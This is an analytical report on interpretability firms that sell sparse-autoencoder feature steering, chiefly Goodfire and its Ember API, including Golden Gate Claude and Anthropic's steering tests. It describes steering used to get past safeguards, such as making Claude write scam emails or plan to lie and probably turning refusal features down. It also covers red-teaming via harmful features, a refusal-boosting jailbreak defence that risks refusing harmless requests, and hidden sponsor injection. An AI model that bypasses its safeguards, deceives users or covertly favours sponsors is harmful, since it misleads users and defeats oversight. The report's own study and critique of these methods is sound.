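# Business models of interpretability startups that sell feature steering

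## Features, steering and what such a firm can sell

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A few startups sell this work to companies and research institutes. The best known, Goodfire, began with *feature steering*, which lets a customer pick a concept inside a language model, such as conciseness, and turn it up or down while the model runs, without retraining it. Goodfire withdrew that public product in February 2026 and now sells other uses of the same knowledge. People who care about AI safety have reason to follow where these firms get their money, since a firm paid to make chatbots sound on-brand may do different research from one paid to find out whether a model is dangerous. Both kinds of work use much the same arithmetic, so telling them apart requires a rough understanding of the technique.

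### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, $x$, and passes the list to the next layer. A single entry in $x$ seldom means anything a person could name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, which is that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many entries. The model can represent more concepts than $x$ has entries because the directions only need to be almost at right angles to one another. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

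A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these features. Its first half, the encoder, computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, $b_e$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $f(x)$ holds one number per feature: how active that feature is on this token. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from those activities:

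$$x \approx \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed vector $b_d$ plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active features.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

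The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token (hence the "sparse" in the name), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

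Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the method works on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. For 82% of the features in the smallest SAE, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which suggests that these features did not merely duplicate individual neurons. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Goodfire built its product on SAEs for two of Meta's openly available Llama models. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, each covered a single layer, with 91 features active in the smaller model and 121 in the larger.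 A buyer of this technology therefore gets only a partial view of a model's activity at one layer.

The features also come without names. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of detectors whose labels nobody knows yet. A person or, usually, another language model has to read the texts on which a feature fires and write a label for it. Customers find features through these labels, so a wrong label leads them to adjust the wrong feature.

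### The steering step

Steering edits $x$ partway through the model's computation. In the procedure that Templeton and colleagues introduced and Jørgensen and Hansen write out, the SAE first encodes and decodes $x$, and the software stores the part that the reconstruction missed, $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then replaces the activity of feature $i$ with a chosen strength $c$, decodes again, and adds $e$ back so that nothing outside the SAE's vocabulary gets lost. Everything cancels except one term:

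$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

The later layers run on $x'$ instead of $x$, and the same edit happens at every token. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a simpler version in its experiments, adding a fixed multiple of $d_i$ regardless of how active the feature already is. The formula above holds the feature at $c$, so the edit gets smaller as the feature's original activity gets closer to $c$.

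A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let $x$ have only two entries, $x = (3, 0.5)$, and let the SAE have three features with the directions in the table below. For simplicity the encoder's rows equal these directions, each encoder offset is $-0.5$, and the decoder offset is zero. The encoder gives $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ for formal tone and $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the sea. For pirate talk it gives $-1.8 + 0.4 - 0.5 = -1.9$, which ReLU turns into zero. Now steer pirate talk to $c = 5$:

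$$x' = (3, 0.5) + (5 - 0)(-0.6, 0.8) = (0, 4.5)$$

Running the encoder again on $x'$ gives the last column.

| Feature | Direction $d_i$ | Activity before | Activity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | $(1, 0)$ | 2.5 | 0 |
| The sea | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 4.0 |
| Pirate talk | $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | 0 | 3.1 |

The edit targeted only the pirate feature, but it also removed the formal tone and introduced the sea, because the pirate direction is not at right angles to the other two. When vectors have thousands of entries, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so less of the edit spills over onto any one neighbouring feature. The spillover still grows with $c$, which is one reason heavy steering tends to change things the customer wanted left alone.

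In a real model, the effects can be very specific. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on code that adds numbers. When they held it at five times its normal maximum while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Another feature responded to errors in code. Turning it up on correct code made the model produce an error message for a bug that did not exist, and turning it far down on faulty code made the model give the output that correct code would have produced. These results are good evidence that the features help cause the model's behavior. But they are hand-picked demonstrations, and Templeton and colleagues note that one of the code results depended on the details of the prompt. A customer needs stronger evidence that the effect holds across thousands of ordinary conversations.

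### Reading without changing anything

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect something, without changing the output. The standard kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold. Researchers obtain the weights $w$ from labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) credits the idea to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio.

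One row of an SAE's encoder computes the same sum, so an SAE can be used to read a model as well as steer it. Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the beginner's guide to its old product, showed developers how to edit features, or just inspect which ones were active and export the numbers. Developers can also combine reading and steering. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a sales argument from November 2024, gives the example of a customer service agent that reads one feature to detect an angry customer and steers another to give bigger discounts.

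Steering and probes need access to the model's internals. Prompting doesn't, because it changes only the text the model receives. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. In the same piece, Goodfire argued that steering gives finer control than prompting, because developers can set its strength to any value, and that it saves the expense of assembling training data. It conceded that steering cannot teach a model anything new and advised developers to fine-tune if they want to add knowledge.

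### The company

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Ho, the chief executive, and Balsam, the chief technology officer, had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting company that Ho founded. McGrath, the chief scientist, had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Goodfire is based in San Francisco and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In its first funding announcement, in August 2024, Goodfire gave that purpose as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems, and said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. Ho had made the case for commercial firms in a December 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. According to Contrary Research's summary, he argued that for-profit organisations could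 grow much faster than non-profits, and that startups working on short-term safety problems would put themselves in a position to work on long-term ones. Goodfire's later sales are some evidence on whether that second prediction was right.

### Four kinds of sale

These firms sell four kinds of products and services. *Customisation* makes a model behave in a way that suits the buyer's taste or brand. *Capability improvement* makes a model do the buyer's task better or more cheaply. *Discovery* is a sale or partnership in which the buyer wants new scientific knowledge extracted from a model. *Safety assurance* gives the buyer evidence about harmful model behaviour or protection against it.

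The same SAE and feature can be used in all four kinds of deal, so the method does not determine which kind a deal is. Suppose a firm trains an SAE on a model that reads hospital records and drafts letters to patients, and finds a feature that is active when the patient is frail. A chain of private clinics thinks its letters sound gloomy and pays to have the feature turned down. This is customisation, and the clinics receive only a setting. A hospital pays to feed the feature's activity into its system for predicting readmissions, because this makes the predictions more accurate. This is capability improvement. A research institute pays to learn which combinations of blood results activate the feature, since one of them might be an early sign of frailty that doctors have missed. This is discovery, and the institute will probably want to publish. The hospital's board hears a rumour that the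 model recommends less treatment for patients it represents as frail, and pays the firm to investigate and report to the board, which can take the model out of use. This is safety assurance.

The way to classify a real case is to ask what outcome the buyer pays for and, if that leaves doubt, who receives the findings. The second question helps with cases such as hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, because reducing them makes a product both better and less harmful. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reported in February 2026 that the company had halved hallucinations in one language model. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath, the method used a probe for hallucinations both to steer the model as it ran and to supply a reward signal for further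 training. The sale is a capability improvement if the findings go only to a product team that wants higher accuracy, but if they go to a regulator, or to a risk officer who can hold up a release, the buyer is paying at least partly for assurance.

A refusal feature can be turned up or down, and the firm that sells the control does not necessarily choose which. The direction of the edit can matter more than the seller's description, since almost everything is marketed as "reliable" and "safe". When Goodfire launched Ember, its steering interface, in December 2024, it promoted a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The software detects the pattern of a jailbreak and turns up the refusal feature. A month earlier, Goodfire had listed as a benefit of customisation that developers could have a model engage in ways it previously would not. Templeton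 and colleagues also found that steering can get around a model's safeguards.

### What the financial evidence can support

Goodfire has not published a breakdown of its revenue by product or customer, so outsiders cannot tell what share comes from each kind of sale. Company-profile sites do not fill this gap. One entry, headed *Goodfire*, updated in April 2026 and labelled as fact-checked, lists the company's revenue as $150 million and cites this as a sign of strong demand for its product. The same entry lists Goodfire's February 2026 funding round as $150 million, an amount Goodfire's own announcement confirms. The site almost certainly entered the investment as revenue by mistake.

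Smaller errors are also common. Exa's *How Much Did Goodfire Raise?* (2025) puts the company's founding in 2023. Contrary Research, generally a much more careful source, dates Goodfire's first partnerships to before 2024, which cannot be right because it also says the company began in June 2024.

The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of list prices, named customers, the terms of known contracts, the products Goodfire launched and dropped, and the money it raised. A price per token is little help in estimating income unless one also knows how many tokens customers bought. Funding reflects what investors expect, which may have little to do with what customers pay today. Named organisations are better evidence because they at least show who wanted the work and for what, but a "partner" may pay a fee or may contribute a model and data in exchange for expertise. In its February 2026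 announcement, Goodfire refers to "our partners and customers" and names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but does not indicate which of them pay.

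## Golden Gate Claude: the demonstration and its influence

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had located the model's feature for the bridge and greatly increased its activation. Goodfire put a similar steering demo online four months later, but the dated evidence does not show that one led to the other. Anthropic tested steering with a small group of developers and does not appear to have ever sold it.

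### Finding the feature and turning it up

The demo grew out of the study by Templeton and colleagues, which Anthropic published on 21 May 2024. Their largest SAE had too many features to read through, so they searched it with prompts. They gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and read the labels of the features most active on the word "Bridge". The top feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. When a single prompt mostly turned up features for grammar or punctuation, the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on all the relevant prompts and inactive on unrelated ones.

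Templeton and colleagues then checked the feature's label by having Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, score about a thousand of its activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while some of the weak ones were references to other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. It is harder to measure whether the feature fires every time a text is about the bridge, and they left that for later.

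To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature also affects behaviour, Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times the highest value it had reached in the SAE's training data. When a user asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Most features had to be set outside their natural range to produce interesting effects. The researchers suspected that this was because a concept normally activates several related features together, so a single feature has to be exaggerated. They typically used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

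Templeton and colleagues also made a rough comparison with a method that takes less compute. It steers with the difference between the model's activity on one or two examples of a concept and its activity on counterexamples. They picked seven cases in which feature steering had worked. The other method did about as well in two of them and failed in the other five. They accepted that it might match or beat features if researchers gave it more examples. A customer with plenty of examples may therefore not need to buy an SAE.

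### Twenty-four hours in public

Later the same week, Anthropic let users talk to the steered model by clicking a bridge logo on its chat site. According to Anthropic, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge in the fog. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, recorded that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate" and that its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a box of bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. The steering had clearly worked, but it had also made the recipe unusable. Anthropic had warned users to expect odd and even jarring behaviour, and it took the model offline after 24 hours.

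Anthropic said it wanted people to see the impact interpretability work could have. It argued that being able to find and alter a feature is evidence of understanding. It stressed that nobody had told the model to play a bridge or trained it further on text about bridges, and it called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity. The edit was precise in that it touched one feature, but "surgical" was a stretch because it affected almost every answer the model gave.

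Anthropic ended the announcement by saying that it could use the same technique on features for dangerous code, criminal activity and deception, and that further research along these lines could make models safer. Templeton and colleagues had already tried several such features, mostly by turning them up. When they set a feature for insecure code to five times its maximum, the model wrote a program containing a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. When they set a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. A secrecy feature led it to plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user.

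One experiment made the model more honest. The researchers asked it to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word is still in the conversation. By default, it claimed to have forgotten. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. These results come from a single prompt.

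Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. They had steered mainly to check what the features do. The safety questions they listed for future work were mostly about reading features, such as which ones are active during a jailbreak or when someone asks the model about its goals. The public demo could show only the steering part of this work.

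Willison found Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird". UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes giving Claude 3 Opus the bridge model's answers, presented as an interview with a dementia patient, and asking for a diagnosis. The post also raises a more serious worry that someone could steer a model to favour a particular politician. Both reactions treat steering as a way to change a model's character, and Anthropic's staff soon described it to developers in similar terms.

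### An API for testers

In late June 2024, Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build products on language models. In *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, Albert (2024) reminded the audience of Golden Gate Claude and immediately introduced a steering API, which would let developers steer Claude from their own software. Albert said a few testers were already using it to find features for specific attributes and "turn that dial up or down". He hoped to offer it to more developers "in the very near future".

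The sign-up form for this "Beta Steering API" shows that it was far from a product. Anthropic offered selected applicants a subset of Claude's features, some documentation and example code, and possibly a shared chat channel with its team, in exchange for feedback and publicity. Testers had to agree not to use steering in production systems or customer-facing apps, or to get around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could withdraw access at any time, and the form listed no price. The trade press covered the offer, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* repeated the warning that the technology was still in the research phase.

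The wider release that Albert hoped for seems never to have happened. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record new models, prices and settings in detail, but the entries from late September to 9 November 2026 include no control for steering features. There is no sign that Anthropic charged for steering in between, although a small private arrangement would leave little public trace. In some respects the company now gives developers less direct control than it used to. Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can reject requests that set the temperature, the long-standing setting for how random a model's word choices are.

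Anthropic has not explained why it didn't go further. One plausible reason is that Templeton and colleagues had shown steering could bypass Claude's ethical training, which the form forbids. A company selling access to its own model would therefore have had to police every feature it exposed. Another plausible reason is that Anthropic's next round of tests gave mixed results.

### The October 2024 evaluation

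Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) replaced the hand-picked examples with measurements. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology and steered each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. To see whether steering damaged the model, they used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for general knowledge and PubMedQA for medical research. They measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions on nine kinds of bias, and political leanings with questions about abortion and immigration. They sampled ten answers to each question.

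At steering strengths between −5 and 5, accuracy held up reasonably well for all 29 features, but it dropped sharply beyond that range. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how steering changed the text. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and", and the researchers increased the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias. With no steering, the model gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it used "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing as a female profession. At 12, it no longer mentioned the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

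Anthropic cites the earlier paper for the steering method in its new tests. If both measure steering strength in the same units, the experiment that made Claude identify as a bridge used twice the largest strength that reliably left the model usable in the new tests. The new tests used a simpler, additive kind of steering, but the two kinds have the same effect when the feature is inactive to begin with. Anthropic did not publish the strength it used in the public demo, but output such as the bridge-brick pretzels suggests that it was high.

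Inside the usable range, steering did move the answers, often on the wrong subject as well as the right one. Turning up the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the score for gender bias by 10%, and the score for age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas the feature that was specifically about immigrants raised it by only 3.9%. (For the political questions these appear to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.)

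The gender-bias result shows a problem with buying a feature by its label. A customer might well turn up "gender bias awareness" hoping for a fairer model and get a more biased one. Anthropic explains that a feature's label is not guaranteed to match its effect on the output. A feature that is active in discussions of bias can either increase or reduce bias.

Some features did roughly what a customer would hope. Raising one for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 cut the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, without hurting accuracy on BBQ. That feature and one for neutrality tended to lower bias in all nine categories, though the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy. A steering product for reducing bias therefore had some promise in 2024, but its seller would have had to test each feature against many outcomes before release, which removes much of the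 convenience of adjusting a single setting.

Prompting did about as well in a small comparison. The researchers wrote five prompts on abortion, ranging from strongly in favour of abortion rights to strongly against. The share of anti-abortion answers was about 13% under the two supportive prompts and 83% under the prompt that generally opposed abortion, but only 68% under the one that strongly opposed it. The prompts had side effects too, with the share of anti-immigration answers to questions on immigration varying from 16% to 51% depending on the prompt. Anthropic concluded that neither method was clearly better. But writing a prompt takes almost no effort, while steering first requires training an SAE.

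These numbers have several limitations. The study covered 29 features out of millions, ten samples per question made the results noisy, and multiple-choice answers are a poor stand-in for conversation. The software also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have caused some of the side effects. Even so, Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

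### What Goodfire took from Anthropic

Eric Ho argued for commercial interpretability companies in a forum post five months before the demo, so the demo cannot have given him the idea. Goodfire's founding followed the demo by only weeks, but that timing alone does not show influence. Anthropic's later investment in Goodfire shows interest in the firm but is not evidence of where its product came from.

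There is good evidence that Goodfire built on Anthropic's technical work. On 25 September 2024, *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) introduced Goodfire's first public preview, a chat window in which users could steer a small Llama model. Goodfire trained its sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the settings that Anthropic's interpretability team had published that April, except for the sparsity weight, which it tuned itself. It used Claude to label the features and the same steering method as Anthropic. McGrath also cites SAE research from outside Anthropic and does not mention Golden Gate Claude.

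The preview differed from Anthropic's work in other ways, usually because Goodfire was building for users. Goodfire capped steering at each feature's observed maximum in either direction, while Anthropic had gone to ten times that. Templeton and colleagues had trained their SAEs on general text with no chat transcripts in the format Claude uses. Goodfire trained on chatbot conversations because features from other text transferred less well to chat. It also tried broader mixtures of text and found a wider variety of features, but these seemed much less suitable for steering. At least in this case, the product influenced which features the researchers looked for.

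McGrath also noticed that turning up one feature was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, while preventing a behaviour often meant turning down several, perhaps because the model contained near-duplicate features or because later layers restored what the edit had removed. The bridge demo could not have revealed this asymmetry. It is a problem for the safety case, since a company that wants a safer model will mostly want to prevent behaviours. Goodfire also filtered out many of the harmful features before release and invited safety researchers to request access to them. The filter was a sensible precaution, but it meant that ordinary users of the preview saw fewer of the features that Anthropic had cited as the reason for the research.

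Goodfire's stated motive was close to Anthropic's. McGrath wrote that the only way to really understand a technology is to use it, and Goodfire's *Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, a forum post announcing the preview, described how satisfying it was to turn research into something people could play with. By 20 November 2024 the company was writing for buyers. Goodfire proposed that a business with ten kinds of customer could adjust features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts. It also suggested sliders for users' preferences, a distinctive brand voice for a customer service agent, and music software that could turn the trumpets down. Another example was "Conscious Llama", a model steered to engage deeply with questions about consciousness, which the unmodified model did not do. Of Goodfire's early material, this most resembles Golden Gate Claude and may well have been influenced by it,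 though the post does not credit any source.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later reproduction on an open model, credits the Golden Gate Claude demo and its paper with sparking wide interest in steering. The evidence that the demo influenced investors is weaker. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with Ho, praises "successful model editing demonstrations" but does not connect them to Golden Gate Claude.

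The demo probably made Goodfire's pitch easier to explain, since many developers had seen or heard of a steered model by the autumn of 2024. Anthropic's evaluation should have made the pitch less convincing. Goodfire's November post, which argued for steering over prompting, appeared less than four weeks after the evaluation and did not mention its results.

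## The Ember interface: selling steering by the token

Goodfire opened its steering tools to the public on 23 December 2024 as Ember, an API, which is a service that a developer's software calls over the internet. Goodfire launched it with two of Meta's Llama models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. It named three early users: the Japanese online retailer Rakuten; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; and Haize Labs, which attacks models to find their weaknesses.

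Customers were paying partly for convenience. To steer a 70-billion-parameter model without Ember, they would have to run it on expensive chips, record its activity on a large body of text, train an SAE on the recordings and label the features. Contrary Research identifies computing power and efficient code as the bottlenecks in the recording step. Goodfire did this work once for all its customers. But at launch it promised to release the SAEs openly within weeks, and it later released them. Anyone with suitable hardware could then steer the same features without paying Goodfire, so the company could still charge for hosting and tools, but hardly for the features.

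Goodfire addressed the launch post mainly to AI researchers, inviting them to use Ember to speed up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A month earlier, it had been pitching brand voices and sliders to businesses. Goodfire addressed both audiences in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published alongside Ember, saying it hoped easy access would lead to new research and new products. Researchers and businesses buy very different numbers of tokens, which matters for a product priced per token.

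### From a request to an altered model

A developer began by creating a "variant", a short record of which base model to use and what edits to make while it ran, rather than a second copy of the model. The developer then had to find the right features, which Goodfire admitted was a challenge in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Ember offered three ways to find them.

With *feature search*, the developer typed a phrase such as "talk like a pirate" and got back the features whose labels were closest in meaning.

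For *contrastive search*, the developer supplied two equally long lists of example conversations, pairing each unwanted reply with a wanted one. In the example in Goodfire's early developer documentation, a user asks how the model is, and the reply is "I'm doing well" in the first list and "Arr my spirits be high" in the second. Ember looked for features that distinguished the two lists. The comparison can also pick up accidental differences, such as old-fashioned grammar, so the developer could add a description ("pirate") and have Ember rank the results by how well they matched it.

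With *Auto Steer*, the developer only had to write a short description of the desired behaviour, and the software chose the features and their strengths. This was the easiest method, but it gave up much of what was supposed to set steering apart from prompting, since the developer again typed a sentence and hoped the model would behave accordingly. The developer could still review and change the list of edits afterwards.

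The developer then set the strengths, using one of two modes described in the early documentation. "Pin" holds a feature at a fixed value, as in the steering formula given earlier, so the feature is equally active on every token, even where it is irrelevant. "Nudge" adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the feature's existing activity, which still rises and falls with the text.

Edits could also depend on which features were active. In one example from Goodfire's guide to conditional edits, Ember sets a pirate feature to 0.4 when the activity of a whale feature passes 0.75, so the model talks like a pirate only when whales come up. A condition could instead stop the answer midway or run the developer's own code. Developers could combine conditions with "and" and "or", or describe a condition in words and have Ember generate it.

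Finally, the developer saved the variant as a small text file and called it from an application. Goodfire made its service compatible with OpenAI's software kit, so a company already using that kit could switch by changing the web address and attaching the list of edits. Switching away was just as easy. The edits were harder to move to another model, because each feature belonged to one SAE trained on one model. A company that moved to a newer model would have to find its features again, but it could usually keep its prompts and adjust them.

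In the conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025), a member of Goodfire's technical staff, demonstrated the process on a real failure. Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as Bissell asked. When Bissell clicked on the word "confidential" in the conversation, Ember listed the features active there, including ones for professionalism and for sensitive, protected information. After Bissell raised the sensitive-information feature by about 60%, the model refused to give the address. Ember improved on ordinary debugging here because its list of active features suggested what to change. But the demonstration covered only one prompt and one refusal. A developer would also want to know how often the steered model leaked the address over hundreds of attempts, and whether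 it had started to withhold information that users were entitled to see.

### The advertised uses

Goodfire published worked examples of what developers could build, and Contrary Research described most of them in its profile. The table sorts them by what a buyer would pay for.

| Advertised use | What Ember does | Kind of sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tone control | Raises or lowers features such as friendliness and conciseness | Customisation |
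| Brand-triggered retrieval | Detects talk of drinks or a brand, then gives the model a sponsor's material | Customisation |
| Sentiment classifier | Reads three features to judge financial news | Capability improvement |
| Sorting text | Reads sarcasm features to filter tweets | Capability improvement |
| Switching prompts | Detects a request for code, then supplies detailed coding instructions | Capability improvement |
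| Removing knowledge of celebrities | Holds celebrity features at negative values | Safety assurance or customisation |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Detects an attack, then raises a refusal feature | Safety assurance |
| Red-teaming | Steers a model towards harmful behaviour to find its weaknesses | Safety assurance |

Four of the eight uses that Goodfire advertised for its steering product at launch involve reading features but not steering them. The classifier and the sorting tool only read features, while brand-triggered retrieval and prompt switching read a feature and then change the text that the model receives.

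Tone control was the clearest example of customisation. Contrary Research illustrates it with a request for a model that is "70% friendly, 50% concise, and 80% professional". These percentages make steering sound more exact than it is, because setting a feature to 70% of some maximum does not make the answers 70% friendly, and raising one feature can disturb others when their directions overlap. Goodfire had some evidence of gradual control in its November 2024 sales piece, which charted average answer length at different strengths of a conciseness feature. But length is easy to measure, and a shorter answer may have left out something the user needed.

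The brand example shows most clearly how customisation could work against users. Goodfire proposed a system that inserts "brand deal data" into answers about products. If a company had a deal with Coca-Cola and a user asked about drinks, Ember would stop the model partway through its answer, add details of the deal to the instructions and let the model continue. Contrary Research presents the technique as a way to reduce delay and cost, because the software looks up extra material only when it is relevant. Using it to look up a product manual, for example, would make the model more capable, but in this case the buyer is paying for answers that favour a sponsor.

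Bissell demonstrated a version of this on stage by asking what to drink with pizza. The model began with general remarks, then the beverage feature activated and the model recommended Coca-Cola. The user saw one continuous reply with no sign of the intervention. The demonstration didn't show how the model would have answered without it, and there is no evidence that an advertiser ever paid for such a system. Still, Goodfire chose this example, which is hard to reconcile with its stated aim of making AI more trustworthy.

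Goodfire's launch post gave a number for only one use, a classifier that judged whether financial news was positive or negative. Goodfire ran the articles through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the activity of selected features and searched for the combination that best predicted the sentiment. It settled on three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about whether each feature exceeds a threshold, then reached 75% accuracy. The tree is appealing because a person can read all of it and see why it labelled an article as it did. But 75% is difficult to judge without knowing how accurate a simple prompt would be on the same articles, or what share of them were positive. Goodfire suggested only that such classifiers may be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning and could work better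 on new data.

Goodfire's *Removing Knowledge* offered a model variant intended to have no knowledge of famous people. According to Contrary Research, the purpose was to avoid harmful content about real people, and the steered model described Brad Pitt only as "a very interesting character" and a human who designs and creates things. Such a variant could be sold as safety assurance to a publisher worried about defamation, or as customisation to a games company that wanted a character who had never heard of Hollywood. "Removing" is too strong a word, because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and the facts return when the edit is switched off. The Brad Pitt answer also replaced true information with something vague and partly invented, so a publisher might not consider it better.

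### Jailbreak resistance and the work with Haize Labs

Goodfire described the jailbreak defence, which combines a jailbreak detector with a refusal feature, as one of the uses it was most excited about. To test the defence, Goodfire applied it to a model and gave the model jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset for measuring whether models comply with forbidden requests. In the text of the announcement, Goodfire described the result as a drastic increase in robustness with no effect on performance, speed or cost, but gave no figures for the attacks stopped or the performance kept.

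The second half of that claim depends on the detector, because the edit leaves ordinary conversations alone only if the detector can tell them apart from attacks. Suppose one request in a thousand is a jailbreak and the detector wrongly reacts to 1% of ordinary requests. For every attack, the edit will then also apply to about ten harmless requests, making the model more likely to refuse them. A test containing only jailbreak prompts cannot reveal this problem. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an independent test on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini published a month before Ember, found that steering refusal made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but could also lower its scores on general benchmarks.

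The red-teaming work began before Ember. Haize Labs is a business that red-teams language models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. It dates its joint post with Goodfire to 25 September 2024, the day of Goodfire's first public preview. Red-teamers normally work only with prompts. With access to features, Haize Labs could look for those connected with harm and refusal and steer the model directly towards bad behaviour.

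Steering a model into harmful behaviour shows what it is capable of, but not necessarily what an attacker could make it do, because someone typing into a chat window can't turn features up. The result is more worrying for openly available models such as Llama, because anyone can download them and edit their internals. Contrary Research also describes a second method, in which the red team leaves the model unedited and searches automatically for prompts that make its harmful features more active. It can then try those prompts on other models, including ones whose internals it can't see. A successful prompt is direct evidence of a weakness that an attacker could use.

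This collaboration is the best evidence that Ember had a use in safety assurance. In 2025 Bissell still listed Haize Labs as using Ember for red-teaming, so the arrangement outlasted the launch publicity. Goodfire thanked Haize Labs as an "early partner", which could mean that Haize Labs paid, received free access in return for publicity, or shared the work as an equal.

### Safeguards on the public version

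Like the September preview, Ember came with a filter for harmful features and an offer of access for safety researchers. Goodfire promised to evaluate each researcher's request carefully. The company says it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also monitored and filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs.

The feature filter could miss a harmful feature that was mislabelled, but the output filter might still catch the resulting text. The published measures do not include a limit on the direction of an edit. Ember accepted negative values, as the celebrity example shows, and the jailbreak defence relied on a refusal feature that developers could adjust. A user could therefore probably have turned refusal down, leaving text moderation as the main barrier. Moderation applied only to Ember, not to people who ran the openly released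 SAEs on their own machines.

The feature filter also hindered safety research. Red-teamers often want exactly the features that Goodfire removed, so some of the customers most interested in safety could not simply sign up and start work. Businesses adjusting a chatbot's tone did not have this problem, so the self-service product suited customisation better than safety work.

### What a customer was worth

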